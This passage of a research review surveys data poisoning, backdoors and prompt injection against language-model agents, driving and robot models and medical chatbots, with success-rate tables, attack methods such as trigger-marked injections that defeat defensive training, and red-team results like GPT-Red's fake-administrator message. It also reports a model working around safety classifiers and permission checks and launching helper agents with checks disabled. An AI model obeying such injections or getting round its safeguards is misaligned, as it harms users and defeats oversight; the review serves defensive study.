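Poison can also make a model easier to attack with prompt injections the attacker hasn't written yet. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, added 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones used for preference training. The poisoned examples rewarded the model for answering an injected instruction instead of the user's. They then ran the same handwritten injection against models trained with and without the poison, on 49 pairings of text tasks such as spam detection and summarisation.

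They scored the results from 0 to 1 in two ways. The loose score requires only that the model do the injected task correctly, and the strict score also requires that it not do the user's task.

| Model | Strict score, clean → poisoned | Loose score, clean → poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 → 0.66 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.56 |
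| Falcon 7B | 0.40 → 0.51 | 0.43 → 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini (supervised fine-tuning) | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.59 |

The loose score matters more to an attacker who wants the agent to finish the user's task without arousing suspicion. By that measure, the poison helped much less on Llama 3. The four open models' scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than three percentage points, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would probably miss the attack.

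Another control shows that the form of the poison matters. When Shao and colleagues used a conventional trigger word, Llama 3 became no more vulnerable to injections. When their trigger was the wording that introduces an injection, without the injected instruction itself, the strict score rose by 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the full method. The poison also made the model more vulnerable to four other styles of injection.

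Shao and colleagues did not test defences designed for prompt injection. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such defences in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, using a backdoor that makes the model follow an injected instruction only if a trigger marks it. They poisoned 2% of 100,000 instruction-tuning examples, then trained the models further with StruQ or SecAlign, which teach a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. In the test below, the injected instruction told the model to output a phishing link. Each cell gives the success rate of the best of five handwritten injections, then that of the injection marked with the trigger.

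| Model | After StruQ | After SecAlign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.2% / 100% | 0.4% / 97.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.0% / 96.4% | 0.4% / 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.4% / 100% | 0.0% / 98.2% |

The backdoor probably survives because none of the injected instructions in the defensive training carries the trigger.

The attack was weaker in some other tests. SecAlign halved the attack's success rate on Mistral when the injection asked for an advertisement. When the injection asked for a password that the system prompt told the model to protect, the attack succeeded 59–89% of the time after defensive training. On Qwen2, 0.5% poison worked about as well as 2%, but with 0.1%, or 100 examples, the success rate fell to around 70% without a defence and 7% after StruQ.

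The trigger was arbitrary, which is another sign that an attacker with enough poison doesn't need to search for one. The comparison omits optimised strings, so the table doesn't show whether GCG alone could have beaten either defence.

### What does the extra access buy?

The studies differ in what the attacker must control and in whether they measured actions.

| Study | Access in advance | Access while the system runs | Outcome |
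| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qiang and colleagues | Instruction data and a related model's gradients | Text the model reads | Text |
| Cui and colleagues | The whole fine-tuning process | Text the model reads | Text |
| Chen and colleagues (AgentPoison) | The agent's memory and an encoder's weights | The user's request | Actions and answers |
| Yang and colleagues (MemoryDojo) | A test copy of the memory system | One tool result | Actions |
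| Shao and colleagues | Preference or instruction data | Text the model reads | Text |
| Chen and colleagues (marked injections) | Instruction data | Text the model reads | Text |

For an attacker who could already inject text, the benefit of adding poison depends on how well injection works alone. Let q be the chance that the poison gets into the model's training data. If injection succeeds at rate s without the poison and s′ with it, poisoning raises the average success rate by

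q · (s′ − s)

If q is 10%, marked injections would raise the attack success rate by 9.7 percentage points against Qwen2 after SecAlign, but would not raise it against the undefended model, because the best handwritten injection already worked every time. Better defences against injection therefore give attackers more reason to poison the training data.

An ordinary backdoor already requires both kinds of access, so the main advantage of the marked injection is flexibility. The poisoned data doesn't have to name account C, because the invoice can supply any account number later. But the invoice then has to contain an instruction, which an ordinary backdoor doesn't need.

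Neither study of poisoned obedience tested tool calls, so the closest evidence on actions is still the environment-poisoning experiment with student agents.

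## What happens when the decision is physical or medical?

Backdoors and optimised strings also work on models that decide how a car drives, how a robot arm moves or what a patient should take. Researchers have tested these attacks mostly in simulators and on written cases. In a real car or hospital, a separate controller or a clinician might still stop the action. The experiments therefore measure how often a model makes the attacker's decision, not how often someone gets hurt.

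### Three ways to trigger a driving model

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents BALD, a set of backdoor attacks on language models that make driving and household decisions. The model receives a written description of the scene, reasons in text and picks an action. The attacker fine-tunes a model for this work and publishes it for others to download. Because the attacker controls all the training data, they can poison as much of it as they like, as long as the model still drives well enough for people to want it.

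Researchers backdoored GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. On a simulated highway, where the model should choose the lane with the longest time to collision, the backdoor makes it choose a different one. On city streets, the backdoor makes it accelerate towards an obstacle. In a simulated home, it makes a robot put a knife on a bed.

The simplest trigger is a rare phrase in the description of the scene. The researchers had a language model propose phrases and kept one that barely affected an unpoisoned model. To use it, an attacker has to break into the running system and alter the description.

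An attacker needs no such access to use a scene trigger. The backdoor responds to a situation, such as a certain everyday object in the road, so the attacker only has to put the object there.

The third method targets driving agents that retrieve similar past situations from a database to guide their next decision. The attacker adds a factually correct note to the database that describes one scene in detail and contains the trigger phrase. When the car meets a similar scene, the agent retrieves the note and the phrase sets off the backdoor. AgentPoison also relied on retrieval, but its attacker couldn't train the model and had to search for a trigger string instead.

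The phrase worked 100% of the time for all three models in both driving tests. Accuracy on normal driving stayed within four percentage points of a model fine-tuned on clean data. A poison rate of 7.5% was enough for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Jiao and colleagues also tested the phrase on cleanly fine-tuned models, a control missing from the experiments with searched triggers. It changed those models' accuracy by at most eight points, so the poison caused nearly all of the phrase's effect.

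Poisoned notes worked 95% to 100% of the time on the highway, where they described one unusual car. On city streets, where they described a common object, the agent retrieved them in only 35.5% of cases. The backdoor worked every time the agent retrieved them, so the attack's overall success rate was also 35.5%. The street database held just 3 poisoned notes and 25 clean ones. In a database of thousands, the agent would have more clean notes to retrieve instead of a vaguely worded poisoned one.

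### Near-miss scenes

A backdoored model can easily learn a scene trigger too broadly. In a first version of the street attack, GPT-3.5 accelerated in 94% of the trigger scenes but also in 96% of scenes that only resembled them, so a car's owner would soon notice the unwanted acceleration.

The researchers therefore added near-miss scenes, which differ slightly from the trigger scene and come with a correct decision. This cut false alarms to about 10%, but the attack then worked only 18% of the time. They then gave the two kinds of example different styles of reasoning. In the poisoned examples, the model first states that a made-up traffic rule applies, then reasons from that rule. With this change, the attack worked 78% of the time and caused false alarms in 12% of near-miss scenes.

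| Model and test | Normal accuracy, clean → backdoored | Attack success | False alarms in near-miss scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, highway | 100% → 78.0% | 95.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5, street | 72.0% → 64.0% | 78.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 2, highway | 100% → 93.5% | 74.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2, street | 70.0% → 66.0% | 86.0% | 16.0% |
| PaLM 2, highway | 99.2% → 80.6% | 100% | 42.0% |
| PaLM 2, street | 74.0% → 70.0% | 36.0% | 2.0% |

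The paper's abstract describes success rates above 65% and up to 90%, but the full results run from 36% to 100%. PaLM 2 had both the lowest and the highest rates, and its false alarms rose and fell with its success rate. The scene trigger did more damage to normal driving than the phrase did. On the highway, GPT-3.5 lost 22 points of accuracy compared with clean fine-tuning. It was still more accurate than the original model, which scored 68.8%, and someone downloading it might compare it only with the original.

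In the simulated home, the phrase and the poisoned notes worked every time, and the scene trigger worked 85% of the time. Even after clean fine-tuning, the robot completed only 40% of ordinary tasks.

Defences that look for odd words did little against the scene attack. One such defence removes the words that fit their context worst. Removing ten words cut the phrase attack's success rate on city streets from 100% to 24%, but it also cut normal accuracy from 74% to 64% and took almost eight times as long. The scene attack's success rate fell only from 78% to 76%.

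Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the phrase's success rate on the highway from 100% to 58%, a bigger drop than Boisvert and colleagues saw with web and customer-service agents. Training the model to answer correctly when the phrase appeared eliminated the attack, but a defender would have to know the phrase first. Adding two clean notes mostly protected PaLM 2 from poisoned ones, while adding ten made almost no difference to GPT-3.5.

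### A robot whose own movements are the trigger

An attacker can also hide a conditional rule in a robot's instructions without changing the model's weights. In *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sells access to a robot controller and writes its system prompt, which the customer can't see. The prompt contains a handwritten rule that if the robot's recent actions include a certain sequence of three movements, its next command must be an emergency stop. Because the trigger is the robot's own movements, a filter that checks its surroundings and the user's request would find nothing.

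The researchers tested three open-weight models on simulated four-legged robots that had to leave a room within four minutes. The attack stopped the robot in 269 of 270 trials. In the other trial, the robot started so close to a door that it got out before the attack began. Without the trigger, robots with the same hidden rule escaped in at least 80% of trials.

These figures show that the models follow the rule, which is unsurprising for an explicit instruction. The researchers inserted the three movements into the robot's history after its first twenty steps. They didn't measure how often a robot would make those movements in that order on its own, and the attack's real success rate depends on that. The rule is also in plain text, so the company hosting the model could find it by reading the prompt, which wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the weights.

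### Optimised strings that move a robot arm

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements directly. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones, Robey and colleagues, 2025) applied GCG to these models. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a search for a string that would make OpenVLA, an open robot model, produce a chosen low-level action. The attacker supplied the string once, at the start, and the model kept producing that action over many steps as the camera image changed. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that strings computed on one model also transferred effectively to others, but gives no rates.

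Making a robot finish a different job is harder than making it repeat one movement. To put a bowl in the wrong place, the arm has to reach for the bowl, grasp it, lift it, carry it and release it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for small changes to the user's instruction, typically a misspelt destination, that would produce the whole sequence. A person would still read the altered instruction as the original one.

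To search for misspellings, they record what the robot model would do for each camera image under the original instruction and under the attacker's. A candidate misspelling scores well if it produces an action closer to the attacker's. They then run the best candidates in the simulator and add the new images to the test set, because a misspelling that changes the first movement also changes every later camera image. A candidate scored only on images from a normal run could fail as soon as the robot moved.

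Across nine models, the attack succeeded in 83% to 98% of cases and changed 3.4 characters on average. An attack counted as successful if the robot failed the original task and completed the attacker's. When the team replaced the model's internal activations for the misspelt word with those for the correct one, the robot's first movements stopped heading for the attacker's target. Similar misspellings also made a real robot arm fail its original task.

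These conditions favoured the attacker, who could edit the user's instruction and search separately for each starting position. The team also counted only cases in which the robot could do both tasks when plainly asked. Correcting the spelling before the instruction reached the model cut the attack's success rate against one model from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing the instruction with the nearest entry on a list of approved tasks cut it to 7.4%, though that only suits a robot with a fixed set of tasks.

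Making a robot simply fail takes less effort. When Yan and colleagues tested attacks on OpenVLA, the robot failed 79% of its tasks with GCG strings and 82% with one handwritten suffix that looked like random code. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that a version of OpenVLA tuned for the same set of tasks failed about 24% of them under normal instructions.

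GCG works less well against robots whose language model writes a plan for other software to carry out. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B et al., 2026) reports that jailbreak strings often produce plans with logical errors or calls to functions that don't exist. The robot can't execute such a plan, even if its text is harmful.

### Errors over many steps

Most of BALD's driving results are for single decisions, but a moving car makes several as it approaches an object. If it makes five, and each independently follows the GPT-3.5 street results, the chance that it accelerates all five times is 0.78⁵, or 29%. In a near-miss scene, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.88⁵, or 47%. Real decisions would not be independent, because the description changes little from one moment to the next, so the true figures are probably closer to the single-decision rates of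 78% and 12%. Even so, the scene attack may be less reliable and easier to notice on a road than in the table.

For robot arms, Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a limit on how far errors can build up. They compare the attacked robot with a reference run that reaches the attacker's target. After K steps, the distance d between the two satisfies

d ≤ L · Σₖ α^(K−1−k) · εₖ, for k = 0 … K−1

Here εₖ is the difference between the attacked robot's action at step k and the action that would lead to the attacker's target from the same position. L measures how strongly an action affects the robot's position, and α measures how much a gap can grow from one step to the next. If α is 1.2 and the run has ten steps, an error in the first step counts about 5.2 times as much as one in the last. If α is 0.8, the robot tends to correct itself, and the first error counts about 0.13 times as much as the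 last.

The attacker wants d to be small, so early errors can hurt the attack most when α is above 1. A person or device that nudges the robot early in the task might therefore disrupt the attack. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the attacked model reacts to each new image, so it could recover from the nudge.

### What stands between the model and the motor

A robot usually has other software between the model's decision and the motors. *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes separate modules for planning, choosing an action, turning it into feasible motion and driving the hardware. Some robots also have hardware safety filters. An attacker who has worked out which language model the robot uses may still know nothing about these filters. Jiao and colleagues left system-level defences of this kind to later work.

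If the attack makes the model choose a dangerous action with probability s, and a separate controller blocks such actions with probability c, the chance that the robot carries it out is

s · (1 − c)

If the attack succeeds 78% of the time, as in the street test, and the controller blocks 95% of dangerous accelerations, 3.9% of attacks would get through. The 95% is illustrative, and the formula assumes that the controller blocks dangerous accelerations as often in the attacker's chosen scene as in any other. An attacker who can test the whole car would look for a scene where the controller blocks them less often.

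A controller of this kind also has to recognise the danger. Huang and colleagues point out that whether a movement is safe depends on the situation, since driving forward is harmless in an open space but disastrous near a cliff. A collision sensor can detect an obstacle, but it would not stop an arm that carefully puts a bowl in the wrong place, just as a bank's software would not reject a correctly formatted payment to account C.

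### The same clinical questions, attacked two ways

The medical experiments are more like the misplaced bowl than the crash, because the harmful answer can look like ordinary advice. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared two attacks on the same three tasks. Given a summary of a hospital patient's notes, the model had to advise on COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe drugs or recommend diagnostic tests. The attacks were meant to make it advise against the vaccine, prescribe two drugs that are dangerous together or order unnecessary scans.

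In the prompt attack, the operator of a medical service adds a harmful instruction that the user can't see. The researchers wrote these instructions by hand. To make poisoned training examples, they paired the resulting answers with the normal questions, as in AutoPoison. They fine-tuned on data from 1,000 patients and tested on data from 200 others. The fine-tuned model gives bad advice whenever someone asks one of the three questions, with no special trigger needed.

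Each cell below gives the share of patients for whom the model made the recommendation with no attack, then under the prompt attack, then after poisoned fine-tuning.

| Model | Vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | Ultrasound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% / 6.5% / 20.4% | 1.0% / 61.2% / 60.2% | 43.3% / 93.5% / 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 4.0% / 2.5% | 0.5% / 80.6% / 77.1% | 20.9% / 80.1% / 77.1% |
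| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5% / 2.5% / 12.9% | 3.0% / 86.0% / 94.5% | 40.0% / 98.0% / 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 36.0% / 11.9% / 2.5% | 2.5% / 11.4% / 74.1% | 7.5% / 12.9% / 84.6% |

Prompt attacks and poisoned fine-tuning worked about equally well on the three general models. Prompt attacks mostly failed on PMC-Llama, a medical model, because it is bad at following instructions, but poisoned fine-tuning still worked on it. Under prompt attacks, GPT-4 was less likely to advise against the vaccine when the patient records were published case reports instead of hospital notes, because the reports often included how the patient had fared after treatment.

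For CT scans and X-rays, the effect of the fine-tuning attack levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. This is probably because clean answers to the same questions counteract poison that has no trigger, as with AutoPoison.

General medical exams would probably not reveal the poison. Yang and colleagues call the differences in GPT-4o's exam scores negligible. The largest was a fall from 67.7% to 61.2% on one exam after training on the drug task. That is about three times its standard error, so it may be real, but a hospital would have no cleanly trained copy to compare the model with.

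### Poison in medical training text

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues studied an earlier stage of training by replacing some of a model's training text with medical misinformation. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the text, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The attack works with ordinary false statements and doesn't need an optimised string.

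The share of poison is a hundredth of that in the main command-line experiment, but the goal is also much easier. Alber and colleagues' attacker only wants the model to be wrong about medicine more often, not to produce a particular command. Alber and colleagues also propose checking answers against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

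### Would a clinician catch it?

Neither medical study let a model place an order or give a drug, so a clinician would normally see the advice before it reached a patient. Clinicians would probably catch some errors more easily than others. A pharmacist is likely to recognise a well-known dangerous drug pair, but an unnecessary ultrasound looks like caution, and a missing vaccine recommendation may go unnoticed.

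The models also gave reasons for their bad advice. In the vaccine task, the attack required them to explain why the patient's condition made vaccination risky, and Yang and colleagues warn that such explanations can persuade people without medical training. They also tested whether GPT-4 could tell clean answers from malicious ones, and report an accuracy below 1%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the figure may be the share of malicious answers that GPT-4 caught. They did not run the same test with doctors.

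Normal variation between models makes an attack even harder to detect. Without any attack, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient and Llama 2 70B for only 8%. A hospital that saw a low rate could not tell from that number alone whether someone had tampered with its model.

Even after staff notice bad advice, they may look for the cause in the wrong place. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, warns that hospitals can mistake a fault planted before deployment for an attack on the running system. That could easily happen, because Yang and colleagues found that a hidden prompt and poisoned weights gave much the same answers. Removing a suspicious prompt would fix a prompt attack but leave poisoned weights in place.

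## How exposed are agents in service?

Agents in service are most exposed to prompt injections written in readable text. Published success rates for these attacks range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the number of attempts and the software that checks the agent's actions. Exposure to poisoned training data is harder to measure because developers publish little about the data they use.

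### Why testers write attacks instead of computing them

Most current tests of strong agents use attacks written by people or language models, and few use strings computed token by token. A Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), sets gradient methods aside for two reasons. They need the model's weights, which outsiders have only for open-weight models, and Hofer and colleagues found them less effective on larger and newer models. An OpenAI paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), adds that optimised suffixes often take many queries to compute and transfer poorly.

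This leaves a gap in the evidence, since a model that resists written injections might still obey a computed string. Some evidence suggests the gap is small. OpenAI's attacker model could run programs and often had access to the probabilities its target gave to each token, so it had the means to search for meaningless strings. It was rewarded for successful attacks and ended up producing readable ones. But language models produce readable text by default, so the attacker may not have tried enough meaningless strings to test whether they work.

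An attacker can most easily compute a suffix for an agent that runs on an open-weight model. Those agents are also the easiest to fool with ordinary text, so the attacker seldom needs the suffix. Against a closed model, the attacker has to use a suffix computed on another model, and suffixes computed on Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude. For now, suffixes look like a smaller threat to agents in service than injections in ordinary text. A developer's gradient search on its own frontier model could change that assessment.

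### A public competition

The largest set of human attacks comes from a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, the user asks for urgent emails, and an injection in a marketing email must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also concealed what had happened.

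Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants had not run out of working ideas when the competition closed.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a weakness common to all models that follow instructions. Reuse by participants may be a simpler explanation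 for part of the pattern. They could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another, so some of the 44 may have beaten weaker models before anyone tried them on Opus.

An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on would do best to develop the attack against the most robust model they can query. They can't do this with GCG if the most robust models are closed.

One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks present the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Slight changes in wording were enough to adapt the attack to another task, whereas the computed strings in *SEAL* could fail on the same model when the number of tools changed.

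Some test conditions raised the success rates and others lowered them. Participants could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action the agent had to take, while an attacker sending an invoice would rarely know either. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the rates may understate the risk from skilled attackers, because they average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off. In the rerun, 30% of the attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it, so reasoning may lower the rate slightly.

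### An attacker trained by self-play

Human testers are slow and expensive, so OpenAI trained a model to replace some of their work. Wallace and colleagues describe how the attacker, GPT-Red, learned by playing against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. Each round had five steps:

1. The training program picks an ordinary agent task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as leaking a password or deleting a folder.
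2. GPT-Red may edit one tool result or a few unprotected files. It tries out drafts on the defender, sees how the defender responds and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender encounters the attack and carries on with its task.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards GPT-Red if it achieved the goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished the user's task.

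As defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find others. In early trials with a single defender, it often settled on a few tricks. Using a varied group of defenders prevented this. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

GPT-Red's early attacks were direct commands to the model to ignore its instructions. Later ones imitated the model's reasoning, so the model treated the injected text as its own earlier reasoning. In one example, a user asks for the agenda of a sports camp, and text on a web page gets GPT-5.1 to add a line telling parents to wire their fees to the attacker's account.

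OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) compares the GPT-Red model with people in a copy of the Gray Swan competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. Much of this advantage seems to come from testing drafts. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write one attack without querying the defender, and much better when it could query it. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

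OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message with fake metadata that made it appear to come from an administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. GPT-Red had only approximate information about how the system worked, so this test is a better guide to a real attack than most benchmark results. However, the vending machine's agent is supposed to take requests from people who message it, unlike an agent reading an invoice, which should not follow instructions in the invoice.

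OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results vary a great deal with the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share resisted |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-Red, typed into the chat (direct injection) | 99.95% |
| GPT-Red, in the competition's scenarios | over 96% |
| Imitations of the model's reasoning | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Recorded human attacks from the competition | 100% |
| Attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | just over 50% to 89% |

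The first figure is the most impressive, but it covers text that a user types, so it does not apply to the invoice. For the last row, OpenAI trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also tested the model on datasets and a whole type of work, agentic coding, that were left out of training. Mistakes in the test labels keep any model from reaching 100%, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. The reported figures are still the best indication of how GPT-5.6 would handle something unfamiliar. In the competition's scenarios, the attacker was the same model that had supplied the training attacks, and a different attacker might do better.

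### A swarm of attackers with harmless goals

By autumn 2026, attacks recorded in the Gray Swan competition had become a poor test of the newest models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran such attacks earlier, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that they now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

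In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues tried a stronger attacker. Eight teams of two agents worked together to find an injection. Each agent could test 20 candidates on the target, for a total of 320 queries. The agents started with a list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, posted notes for their teammates, and saw the best attempts from all the teams.

The 100 test scenarios use harmless target actions unrelated to the user's task. For example, the user books a tutoring session, and the injection has to make the agent record blood pressure readings. The agent must choose the right tool and fill in every number exactly. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions because a model might follow an injection but still refuse a dangerous action, which would hide that the injection had worked.

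With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, these shares of scenarios held out:

| Model under attack | After 150 queries | After all 320 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models. They do well on ordinary benchmarks, so their weakness is not a matter of general ability.

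The results depended heavily on the attacker. When Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash ran the search, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in all 100 scenarios for 150 queries. A tester with access only to those attackers would have reported perfect robustness. A robustness figure can therefore go out of date when a stronger attacker appears, even if the defending model stays the same. The stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. The most successful injections against GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' experiments worked the same way.

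The main results may understate what a patient attacker can do, because the list of strategies stayed fixed during the test. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker start with an empty list and add each success to it, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries fell from 34% to 5%.

In other ways the test was harsher than real use. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the safety filters and other defences that normally surround a Gemini model. They left these defences on in a smaller test with AgentDojo's harmful goals, and the swarm succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios. Attacks on the same model had succeeded in 99% of the larger test's harmless scenarios. The tests also used different attackers, and the smaller one allowed just 25 queries, so the comparison does not show how much the defences contributed.

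Scenarios with harmless goals are a reasonable stand-in for the invoice case, because the unwanted transfer there also looks routine. But the user in the invoice case has named account B, while no instruction in the harmless scenarios ruled out the unwanted action.

### Figures from system cards

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reports that the largest improvement in agentic safety from Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, was in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, attackers failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5.

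The number of attempts matters as much as the model. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. In the public competition, the rate for the same model was 0.5%. These figures are compatible, but a buyer who saw only one could get a very different impression depending on which it was.

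It also matters whether the developer tested the model alone or the whole product. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives both figures for browser agents:

| Model | Without product safeguards | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0.00% |

For the two older models, most of the protection came from the safeguards. A company that built its own browser agent on Opus 4.6 without similar safeguards would have faced a risk closer to the first figure. Even without safeguards, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded only once in 148 scenarios.

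Safeguards around a model can also depend on the model's cooperation. While monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete a user's task. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and none involved an attacker.

Developers are difficult to compare because they report different measurements, and one that publishes more detail can look worse than one that publishes less. In early 2026, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic published attack success rates for each type of agent, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without showing the effect of repeated attempts. Google described the improvement in Gemini 3 over earlier models but gave no absolute rates.

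### Attacks on real products

A good score can also come from testing the wrong thing. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

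Rehberger's attack used a website that gave the agent no harmful instructions. When a user asked for a summary of a page, the server refused the agent's normal request, so the agent tried another tool and received an archive of files. Instead of running the unfamiliar program inside, it wrote its own script. But it ran that script in the unpacked folder, where the script loaded one of Rehberger's files in place of a standard component. Each step was a plausible way to finish the task. This hardly counts as prompt injection under the definition Damianakis and Psounis use, because the model never treated the attacker's text as an instruction.

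Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who used injections for their own benefit, hiding instructions in their papers that asked AI reviewers for favourable reviews. These cases received wide media coverage, but the hidden instructions do not prove that any review changed.

*Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies in which researchers tested agents with impersonation, social engineering and text planted in files or in the agents' memory. Some agents obeyed people other than their owners, altered files or consumed resources without limit.

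The following table sorts the cases on named systems, and the hidden review requests, by cause.

| Case | Circumstances | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for good reviews hidden in papers | Real use | Hand-written text |
| Claude Code running an attacker's file | Researcher's demonstration | Hand-built website |
| Vending-machine agent changing prices | OpenAI's test on the live agent | Text written by GPT-Red |
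| LeChat and ChatGLM leaking conversations | Researchers' product tests | Optimised string |

None of these is a confirmed case of poisoned training in a deployed agent. That is weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen, because poisoning is much harder for an investigator to recognise than injection. An injection stays in the email or web page that delivered it. If a backdoored agent paid the wrong account after reading an ordinary-looking invoice footer, the company would find a normal invoice and probably record a model error. To prove poisoning, someone would have to connect the payment to the footer and then find the training examples that taught the agent to link them.

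### How poison could reach a product

The routes that researchers use in poisoning experiments also exist in commercial training. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It removes duplicates and filters the data with classifiers, and its crawler skips pages that require a sign-in. Removing duplicates would stop an attacker who posted the same document thousands of times, but would probably do less against the documents in the command-line experiment, which stated one rule in 50 different styles.

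Poison can also move quickly from the web to a product. The two models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and their system card is dated September. Text posted that spring could therefore have been in a model on sale within about half a year, if it passed the filters. Anthropic doesn't publish how much text its filters reject, so outsiders can't use Graf and colleagues' method to estimate how likely this is.

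People who work on the data could also poison it. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to choose between responses and to test its models. A worker could submit poisoned preferences like those of Shao and colleagues, but would probably supply a much smaller share of a large developer's data than the share poisoned in that study.

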